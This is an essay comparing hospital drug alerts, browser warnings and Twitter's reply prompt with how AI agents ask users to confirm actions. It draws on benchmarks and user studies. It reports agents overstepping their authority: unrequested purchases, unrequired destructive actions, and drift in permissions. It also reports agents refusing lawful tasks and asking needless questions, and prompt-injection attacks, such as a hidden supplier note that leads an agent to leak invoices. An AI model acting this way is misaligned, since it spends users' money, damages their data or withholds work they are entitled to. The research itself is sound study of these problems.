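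Some users may soon see more certificate warnings. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use ECDSA P-256 cryptographic keys. Visitors to any site that still depends on one of these authorities will get a full-page warning, though presumably no attack will be under way in most cases. Google has contacted every affected authority and told site owners how to replace their certificates before the deadline. Each owner who does so spares every visitor a false alarm. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure it has the right folder can check the user's earlier messages before it asks.

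## Randomised trials in hospitals and on social media

The browser experiments compared different warnings, while hospital trials come closer to comparing a warning with a block. Doctors in most American hospitals order drugs through software that checks each prescription against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. When the software finds a problem, it can show an alert that the doctor may dismiss, or it can hold up the order.

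### Soft and hard stops

Patients who take the anti-clotting drug warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic for a patient already taking warfarin. Software with a soft stop warns then complies: it describes the danger and places the order once the doctor acknowledges the warning. With a hard stop, the order doesn't go through. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, some hard stops let the doctor continue, but only after a substantial step such as consulting a pharmacist.

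Brian Strom, the University of Pennsylvania epidemiologist who led the two trials below, told Penn Medicine, the university's hospital group, that this is one of very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter. Even so, about 300 patients a year at the group's hospitals receive both drugs, and some of them, such as certain patients with HIV, need both.

### Making doctors answer the alert

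One way to strengthen a soft stop is to require a response. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this on orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, another pairing that can cause bleeding. The trial randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts for 16 months. The control group saw the ordinary commercial alert, which needed no response. The other group saw a new alert that required one, and according to the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, prescribers had to pause and enter a specific reason for overriding it.

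Clinicians dropped the drug after 25% of the new alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the ordinary ones (154 of 560). The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the new alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The trial therefore can't exclude a small benefit, but even at the favourable end of that interval, clinicians would have dropped the drug after only about 35% of the new alerts.

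Retyping the important words of a warning helped in the earlier experiments, but a box for reasons only requires people to defend a decision they have already made. A doctor can fill it in without thinking again about the patient. An agent that asks "Why do you want to cancel today?" would probably have the same weakness.

### Nearly blocking the order

In the same month, Strom's team began a trial of what they called a "nearly hard stop" for warfarin and the antibiotic. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes the design. The trial took place at two Philadelphia hospitals, and the final analysis included 1,872 resident physicians (doctors in training) and 99 nurse practitioners. When someone in the intervention group ordered the combination, they saw a message that the system couldn't process it. They could get past the block by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia,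 an infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the interaction, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

The researchers counted a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group and 13.5% of the 148 in the control group. The control group's figure may understate what the phone calls achieved, because a clinician who changed their mind after a call that came later than ten minutes wouldn't have been counted.

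The hospitals' ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the control group was wrong. Six months later the board stopped the trial because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two of whom waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The longest delay was three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm, but David Bates, a doctor who wrote an editorial on the trial, pointed out that the antibiotic is the best treatment for some serious infections. He judged that the delay put the patients who waited for it in more danger than the interaction would have.

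If clinicians had dropped orders at the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 instead of 111. The block stopped about 85 more orders but also led to four known delays. The trial's main measure was prescribing, so its results don't show how many of those 85 patients would have bled, or whether stopping the orders was worth the delays.

The measure also counts it as a success when a distracted doctor leaves a patient without a necessary drug, because the doctor hasn't reordered it within ten minutes. Strom thinks the delays probably occurred because prescribers got distracted and never called the pharmacist.

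An agent's confirmation prompt can fail in the same way, although it is only a soft stop, because it has the same effect as a refusal until someone answers it. Suppose a user asks an agent on the 14th to buy home insurance that starts the next day. The agent notices that the policy excludes flood damage, asks whether to go ahead, and waits. If the user doesn't see the message until the 17th, the house has had no insurance for two days, which is worse than having a policy without flood cover. An agent that asks about something urgent should therefore give the deadline and try to reach the user again before it passes.

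The two trials used different drugs and different control groups, so they don't measure the difference between warning and blocking exactly. Still, blocking clearly changes what doctors do, since the second trial found a gap of 44 percentage points, far larger than any effect of a compulsory answer consistent with the first trial's data.

Strom would use hard stops very sparingly, for cases such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Powers and colleagues took a broadly similar position in their 2018 systematic review of hard stops. TechTarget reports that they think such alerts have an important role, but want designers to test them with users and check carefully for harm. One study in their review suggested that clinicians accepted a hard stop because they rarely saw it.

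### When doctors are right to override

Doctors override most soft stops. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), the most recent review of alerts about drug interactions, estimates an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the high override rate could reflect careless doctors, bad alerts or both.

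The quality of alerts varies widely. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for a US government health agency, cites an analysis of 17 studies in which between 8% and 83% of alerts were clinically relevant. An override rate, like an agent's approval rate, means little without that share. Doctors who override 80% of alerts could be right every time if 20% of alerts are relevant, but if 83% are, they have heeded at most 24% of the relevant ones.

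*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) compared 23 studies by type of alert. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and doctors, judged between 63% and 100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate. Doctors most often said they overrode alerts because they would monitor the patient or because the patient had tolerated the drug before. Many allergy alerts seem to have warned doctors of a risk they had already considered.

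For drug interactions, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95%. Two of the studies began in intensive care units in mid-2016, and doctors in both overrode roughly nine in ten interaction alerts. One study found none of those overrides appropriate, while the other found 82% appropriate. In the studies that reported agreement between reviewers, it was high, but each study had developed its own criteria, which probably explains some of the variation. In all five studies that examined harm, inappropriate overrides were associated with more drug injuries.

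It is even harder to show that repetition makes doctors careless. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found a working definition of alert fatigue in only one of 22 systematic reviews. They argue that fatigue should make doctors override all kinds of alert at similar rates, so a rate that differs sharply by type suggests another problem, such as alerts that don't make the severity clear. They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This is a much better test than a high override rate, for the same reason that a catch rate is more useful than an approval rate.

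It is uncertain whether soft stops help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing but didn't significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The odds ratio for those interactions was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.34, which is consistent with either a useful benefit or none. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) covers 69 studies of several kinds of alert. Almost all the studies found better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes found a benefit there too. Holbrook and colleagues considered only interaction alerts and accepted only randomised trials and prospective cohort studies, which may explain their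 less encouraging result. Their estimate deserves more weight for interaction alerts.

Removing poor alerts seems to help. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary from an American nursing organisation, describes a randomised trial in nine intensive care units. When the software warned only about drug interactions that posed a high risk in intensive care, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. The US government review describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that used more of each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was also better at detecting real problems.

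### Twitter's prompt before an offensive reply

Hospital alerts interrupt professionals at work, whereas Twitter (now X) tested a prompt on ordinary people about to post something rude but generally lawful. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) report a six-week randomised experiment on 219,052 users in *Reconsidering Tweets*. All three worked for Twitter at the time, and the company paid for the research.

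The experiment covered replies in English to other users. When an algorithm flagged a reply as probably offensive, half the users saw a prompt before the reply was posted, at most twice a day. The prompt showed them the reply, asked whether they wanted to review it, and offered buttons to post, edit or delete it. The other half never saw a prompt.

Users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. To find out what the revisions did, the researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals. Applying those results to all the revisions gives this breakdown:

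| Outcome | Per 100 prompted replies |
|---|---|
| Posted unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled | 9 |
| Revised to be less offensive | 8 |
| Revised but equally offensive | 13 |
| Revised to be more offensive | 1 |

The prompt therefore led to some improvement about 17% of the time. Many of the other edits were cosmetic, such as putting asterisks in a swear word. Counting every edit as a success would have nearly doubled the prompt's apparent effect.

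Over the six weeks, users in the prompted group posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group (5.8 per user compared with 6.2). Their total number of replies didn't fall, so the prompt doesn't seem to have discouraged them from taking part in conversations.

The prompts also reduced how often users later wrote replies that qualified for another prompt. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer prompted users wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 20%, but the counts in its table work out to 12.9%.) Prompted users wrote an average of 1.94 qualifying replies, 0.12 fewer than the control group's 2.06. They cancelled or cleaned up about 16% of the 1.94, which removed another 0.31. The total reduction of 0.43 is close to the measured fall of 0.40, so by this rough calculation, later restraint may account for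 about a quarter of the benefit.

The results may overstate users' restraint, because the algorithm that triggered the prompts also measured their effect. Users who learned to disguise their insults would have looked more polite. But people outside the experiment had no reason to evade the algorithm, and 2.9% of their replies to prompted users' flagged tweets were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the control group. This small difference suggests that the conversations did become slightly less hostile.

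Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt, and a smaller share each time after that. Users who eventually saw five or more prompts cancelled as often at their first prompt as users who saw only one, so the decline wasn't simply because the rudest users saw the most prompts. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the prompt's wording and design over time, although the app store experiment suggests that this may only slow the decline.

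People learned almost nothing from the prompt, since they had just written the reply. Its purpose was to interrupt anyone in a "hot state", which is close to Mill's exception for people too excited to think properly. A pause was evidently enough for some of them. The researchers also expected people to post fewer tweets they regretted and so delete fewer afterwards, but deletions didn't change. This is at most weak evidence against the theory, because users deleted an average of 18 tweets each during the experiment and wrote only about two replies that qualified for a prompt. Even a large effect on those two would be hard to see.

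### From doctors and Twitter users to an agent's user

In both settings, the main danger is to someone other than the person who sees the warning. A patient may bleed or go without treatment, and another Twitter user may receive an insult. Some of the people who posted their replies unchanged presumably wanted to offend. A user whose own house will be uninsured has a much stronger reason to heed a warning, so the 69% is a poor guide to how often people would ignore warnings about their own affairs.

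Twitter's prompts were far more accurate than most hospital alerts. Before the experiment, human judges agreed that 95% of a sample of flagged replies were toxic. Yet people sent their replies anyway most of the time, because even an accurate warning gives people little reason to stop if it tells them what they already know. The warning about the insurance gap is likely to work better if the user hasn't noticed the dates.

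An unnecessary prompt on Twitter wastes a few seconds, but in a hospital it can leave a patient without treatment for days. Agents handle both kinds of task, so a prompt that is harmless before a social media post could be dangerous before an urgent payment.

Doctors also differ from an agent's users because they are trained to recognise irrelevant alerts and may have to answer for a bad decision. There is a fair chance that an alert a doctor overrides was wrong, whereas a user who dismisses a warning about an insurance exclusion may simply not understand it. Hospital override rates are therefore weak evidence of how well untrained people would judge an agent's warnings.

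A hospital that blocks a prescription is protecting the patient, so the block isn't paternalistic toward the doctor. The closest parallel for an agent is the landlord's insurance policy, where the tenant bears the risk. If the agent waits for the tenant's reply, that is like requiring the doctor to call the pharmacist, but it is safer because the tenant's furniture stays insured even if the landlord forgets about the request. A patient whose doctor forgot to call had to wait for the drug.

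## Tests of whether agents ask at the right moments

Hospital software raises an alert whenever a prescription matches a fixed rule, but an AI agent often has to judge for itself when to ask for confirmation. It may therefore skip a necessary prompt or give an unnecessary one. The first error lowers confirmation recall, the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent asks. The second lowers precision, the share of its prompts that were necessary.

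Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions need confirmation. An agent that asks about 18 of them and 12 others has a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%. One that asks about all 1,000 would rank higher on recall alone, at 100%, but it is the worse agent because its precision is 2% and its users will probably soon stop reading the prompts.

Perfect recall may also help less than it seems. If an agent asks before 91% of harmful actions and users catch 13.6% of those, the rate among Anthropic's testers, the prompts stop 12.4% of the harmful actions. Asking before every harmful action would raise that to 13.6%. But if the extra prompts lowered the catch rate to 12.4%, the gain would disappear.

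### ChatGPT agent and Operator

OpenAI published the first detailed figures when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It trained the agent to ask before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. Two versions of Operator, the company's earlier browsing agent, scored 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI calls the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures weren't real. For the most serious actions, ChatGPT agent asked 100.0% of the time before payments and changes to permissions (on shared documents, for example), and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages.

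These scores measure agreement with OpenAI's own list of actions that need confirmation, so a company can raise its recall by shortening the list. The system card omits the number of trials, so 100.0% doesn't rule out rare failures. It also omits the rate of needless prompts. Outside testing, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* describes a case in which a user asked Operator only to compare prices, and Operator reportedly spent $31.43 on a grocery delivery without asking.

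An agent also has to wait for the answer. ChatGPT Agent can in some cases move on if the user doesn't respond to a request for feedback, according to its entry in the AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of agents. That may be harmless when the question is about a chart's colour, but a recall score would be misleading if it counted questions whose answers the agent didn't wait for.

### Lawful actions the agent refused

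OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse some lawful actions even if the user confirms them, including gambling, buying regulated goods and transferring money between financial accounts. In tests, the agent refused 97.0% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator.

Account transfers look like good candidates for warn-then-comply. The money is the user's, and a confirmation prompt can state the amount and recipient in one line. The best reason to refuse transfers is prompt injection, since an attacker who takes control of an agent would want it to send money. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it find and leak sensitive data, and a confirmation prompt stops such an attack only if the user reads it.

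That reason is weaker now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newer model resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in internal tests. But in a harder test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time, which is too often for an agent with access to a bank account. A better rule might depend on who receives the money. An attacker gains little from a transfer to the user's own savings account, so the agent could ask the user to confirm such transfers and refuse to pay strangers.

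As a compromise between confirming and refusing, an agent can also hand a step over to the user. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent pauses at log-in screens and lets the user take over the browser. It could likewise fill in a transfer form and leave the user to submit it.

Gambling is a harder case. Many adults can legally bet, but an agent can't easily check a user's age or location, or whether the user has asked betting sites to exclude them. A compulsive gambler's confirmation is also especially weak evidence of a voluntary choice. A developer can defend refusal for these reasons without claiming that betting is unwise, and users can still place the bet themselves.

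### Rules and results in 2026

OpenAI has since changed how its models learn when to ask. ChatGPT agent was trained to follow a single policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that newer models read the policy in their instructions, so the company can revise it quickly and outside developers can set their own. OpenAI also introduced a new test, which makes later scores hard to compare with the original 91.0%. On that test, GPT-5.4 Thinking asked before every payment and high-stakes message, and 94% of the time in general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the next model asked before every payment and 98% of high-stakes messages, and again 94% of the time in general.

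The GPT-5.4 card also lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it tracks in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. This measure is close to precision, but it doesn't cover the computer tasks on which OpenAI measured recall.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared what happened with and without the written confirmation policy. The tasks took place in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and each had a safe way to finish. The figures are the share of tests with each harmful outcome:

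| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved the older model's harmful outcomes but made little difference to Astra, which already avoided most of them. It helped most with transactions, where a rule is easy to write, and did not reduce Astra's data leaks. The comparison leaves out how many extra prompts the policy caused, so it can't show whether the improvement was worth the interruptions.

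Astra also powers dots, the always-on assistants that OpenAI launched in September 2026. Dots look for things to do without waiting for a request, and they have their own confirmation policy. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot finds that a television the user bought has dropped in price, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval.

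Early testers found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI tightened the policy and found that this helped in the scenarios it retested, even when the user had told a dot never to ask permission. A user who says "never ask" hasn't considered each risk that may come up later, so the instruction is poor evidence of consent to an unusual one, even if overriding it may seem disrespectful.

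Dots passed all 17 tests in which permissions explicitly changed during a task, but they have more trouble when the limits of their authority change without announcement. In another test, a dot worked through a series of related tasks whose limits often changed this way. It moderately overstepped its authority in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten.

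Anthropic's browser agent lets users approve a whole website in advance. The *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* says that Claude will still ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. The list doesn't include purchases. Typing in a card number presumably counts as entering sensitive information, but a shop that has saved the card may not require the number again. Users who approve such a shop in advance might therefore not be asked to confirm a purchase.

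### Under-asking and over-asking

Outside researchers have begun to measure both errors. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder, and the agent is about to delete a thumbnail image. In one version the file goes to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the other the deletion is permanent.

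Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and a majority agreed on the label for 149 of them. By their labels, the agent should act in 69 and stop in 80, nearly always to ask permission. The table shows six of the models. The last column is precision, calculated from these counts and Pochampally's error rates, with any response other than acting counted as a stop.

| Model | Stopped when it should | Stopped when it should have acted | Share of stops that were necessary |
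|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.8% | 29.0% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.7% | 23.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 20.0% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.7% | 20.9% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 19.4% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.2% | 25.8% | 65% |

The 79% precision is high partly because more than half of these scenarios called for a stop. If only 20 actions in 1,000 did, a model with Claude Sonnet 5's error rates would stop about 209 times, and only 13 of those stops would be necessary. Real agents should do better, because most harmless actions are more obviously harmless than the test's borderline cases. Still, when real dangers are rare, a modest rate of over-asking can make most prompts needless.

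The labels are also uncertain. The three students were unanimous on only 79 scenarios, and when any two agreed, the third chose the same label about three-quarters of the time. If people disagree this much about when an agent should ask, no agent can have perfect recall and precision for everyone, which is a reason to let users adjust the rules.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models could always ask first, but every one asked less often than when it had only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with the students most often, went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The tasks never mentioned permission and didn't show the proposed action, and either difference may explain the drop. Whatever the cause, a model's judgments about when to ask are a poor guide to whether it will ask while carrying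 out a task.

Written rules worked much better. When the right decision followed from an explicit policy, the three models Pochampally tested got it right at least 97% of the time, and all six of their errors in the main test were needless questions. This fits OpenAI's finding that a written policy greatly reduced unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol. But rules can cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated, and few developers would think to write a rule about insurance start dates.

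### A benchmark that punished asking

Models may have learned from some tests not to ask. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examines a widely used benchmark in which models operate simulated services, such as a file system and a travel agency. The simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions, so a model that stops to ask before deleting a file fails that turn. In the examined benchmark's basic set, 322 of the 734 reference solutions to a turn include a consequential action, such as deleting something, sending a message or spending money, and none of the 322 includes a request for confirmation first. Kovalenko and Redchych had earlier trained a model to confirm such actions, and its score fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

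They therefore added a user who answers. The user says yes to any proposed action that the task requires. If the model proposes a destructive action that the task doesn't require, the user says no and repeats the request. Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, but almost all its useful questions were about what the user meant. It got a yes before only 53 of its 1,402 destructive actions, or 3.8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested on a smaller set, got a yes before 4 of 341.

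Those figures compare badly with OpenAI's 94%, but nobody had told these models to ask permission, and many of the confirmation prompts would have been unnecessary. A user who has just dictated a message and said "send it" doesn't need to confirm it. The destructive actions that the task didn't require are more worrying. Haiku took 24 of these in 200 basic conversations under the original rules, and Sonnet took 17.

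Kovalenko and Redchych also tried labelling each tool as destructive or not, without telling the models what to do about it. This made no measurable difference to any of the eight models. Pochampally's results suggest that a rule such as "ask before using a destructive tool" would have worked better than the label alone, but Kovalenko and Redchych didn't test such a rule.

### Unclear instructions and clear but risky ones

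Most tests of when agents ask use unclear instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives coding agents incomplete requests and finds that how often they ask depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. The same OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in one coding program and 10.5% in another. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long tasks and flags agents that repeat a question or ask for something the user has already told them. Such tests can show whether an agent would ask which of two insurance policies to cancel, but not whether it would mention a week without cover when there is only one policy and the request to cancel it is clear.

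DelegationBench comes closer, because it separates asking permission from asking for a fact and includes pairs of scenarios meant to differ only in their stakes or in whether the user can undo the action. Making an action irreversible reduced how often models went ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65. But 13 of the 24 pairs accidentally changed something else too, so the exact figures aren't reliable. Models also seem willing to comply after asking. When they asked a simple permission question and Pochampally answered yes, they went ahead in 117 of 120 cases.

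These scores don't measure whether the agent told the user what could go wrong. An agent that asks "Cancel this policy?" before every cancellation would have perfect recall, even if it never compared the dates. A test of warnings could use two versions of the insurance case. In both, the user tells the agent on the 8th to cancel the old policy that day. The new policy has already started in the first version and starts on the 15th in the second. The agent should cancel without a warning in the first version and warn, then comply, in the second.

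## Experiments with people who approve agents' actions

Even when an agent asks at the right moment, the person still has to give the right answer. The 13.6% catch rate in the folder example comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

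Only 143 testers stopped the command. Anthropic compared them with its "auto mode", which replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that blocks actions if they look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It also blocked nearly all the commands that testers had stopped, but the testers approved most of what it blocked:

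| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, about 5%. Having a person review the commands the classifier let through would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the doubtful cases might pay more attention than these testers did, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

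The testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat over a session. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Still, the decline is what one would expect from the experiments on habituation.

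With so many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the figure applies to people at their own computers. The testers had no files of their own to lose and could correctly assume that the test environment contained nothing worth protecting. Busse and colleagues found that people heed more warnings when their own money is at stake, so real users may well do better. But they may also do worse, because people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and many real mistakes look less alarming than a command chosen to be clearly dangerous.

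The 89% is also hard to judge because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the testers' harmless commands auto mode would have blocked. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default in its coding agent, so it had an interest in the result. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

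The programmer Simon Willison responded to Anthropic on his weblog the next day. He agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but pointed out that it still misses 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims, especially those about prompt injection. He is inclined to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which would limit the damage from a mistake by either the classifier or the person.

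### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to spare people prompts is to let them decide beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

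One group approved or denied every action. A second group answered only the prompts that a model selected. A third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model chose the prompts | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
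| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approval rate for unrequested actions, when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, they were 20 percentage points behind the first group, who were asked to approve every action. That difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the smaller difference between the rule writers and the second group did not. Most requested actions went ahead under every design. The first group completed 94.1% of them and the second 96.9%, so the first group didn't block more unrequested actions by refusing everything. Writing rules saved about seven prompts per person but didn't reliably save time, since people had to write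 the rules first.

The rules did little because people rarely used them to decide anything, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, users approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically. It is unclear why these users approved so much more often than the others. People weren't asked about actions they had set to "never", so the group's approval rate leaves out the most cautious answers, but this can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Perhaps having written a rule made people feel that they had already been careful, though this can't be tested with Yan's data.

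The group whose prompts a model selected may be more informative. The model let eight requested actions through and asked about the other ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones. Its recall was 100% and its precision 70%, better than any of the agents in the previous section. Yet people who saw only these ten prompts stopped no more of the unrequested actions than people who saw all 18. A session of 18 prompts is probably too short for much habituation, so this isn't strong evidence against asking less often. But it suggests that asking about the right actions isn't enough to make people reject them.

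All these figures depend on treating an unrequested action as one the user should block, which is questionable. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 98 of the 109 people asked about it said yes. Another was buying travel insurance for $12, and accepting that isn't obviously a mistake. Yan also asked participants at the start how they would want the assistant to handle actions like these, and the three designs matched those preferences about equally well. What happened later agreed with them about 75% of the time in the first two groups. The group with rules was about three percentage points below the second group, a difference that could easily be chance.

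Narrower rules might settle more decisions in advance. Nobody can sensibly choose "never" for all spending, but a limit on one shop or one folder is easier to commit to. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built prompts that offer such limits. When an agent wants to search for a price list, for example, the user can allow searches only in the sales folder. The 16 participants in a study chose a lasting permission 3.5 times as often when it had such a boundary as when it covered the whole tool, and 15 of them preferred the new prompts. These results are encouraging evidence that people would use such prompts, but preference doesn't show how many bad actions they would catch.

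### What the prompt tells people

Some people may approve a bad action because the prompt gives them no way to see that it is bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful person could read every word of the prompt and still approve the action.

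Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, 960 in all, about requests like this one. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four prompts. The first briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also quoted the user's original instructions and listed everything the agent had done so far. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put them together, stating just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left the user to judge whether that was allowed.

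| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full history | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points from the first prompt to the last. About 23 of those points came from adding information and only eight from organising it. After adjustment, organising the information reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have had no effect on them. It also seemed to save people about five seconds per decision.

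Although the later prompts worked better, people took about twice as long to answer the last as the first, rated the work as more demanding (43.0 against 27.3 on a standard questionnaire), and turned down more legitimate requests. In the folder example, an unwanted deletion costs the user £1,000 and a wanted one is worth £20. If the last prompt had the same effects on deletions, it would prevent an extra £3.08 of harm per request when one deletion in 100 is unwanted. It would also lose £1.16 in wanted deletions and take about 17 seconds more, worth £0.06 to someone who values their time at £12 an hour. The longer prompt would be better than the short one if more than about 0.4% of deletions were unwanted. For safer actions, the short prompt or no prompt would be better.

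People would probably be less alert to one bad request in 100 than to six in 12, though that calculation assumes they would be equally alert. In Anthropic's study, where a session contained a single dangerous prompt, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous prompts. In Yan's, where seven of 18 actions were unrequested, people who saw every action stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones. In Hossain and colleagues' study, where half the requests were unsafe, volunteers who got the barest prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe ones. These studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the pattern fits Herley's argument that people attend to prompts in proportion to how often they matter. Bad actions are presumably rare in ordinary use, so Anthropic's set-up is more realistic in that respect.

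Hossain and colleagues list other limits. Only 20 people saw each prompt, they were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Stating the consequence also didn't help with requests whose danger depended on several earlier steps. With each of the last two prompts, people approved seven of 30 such requests.

### People who feel sure and are wrong

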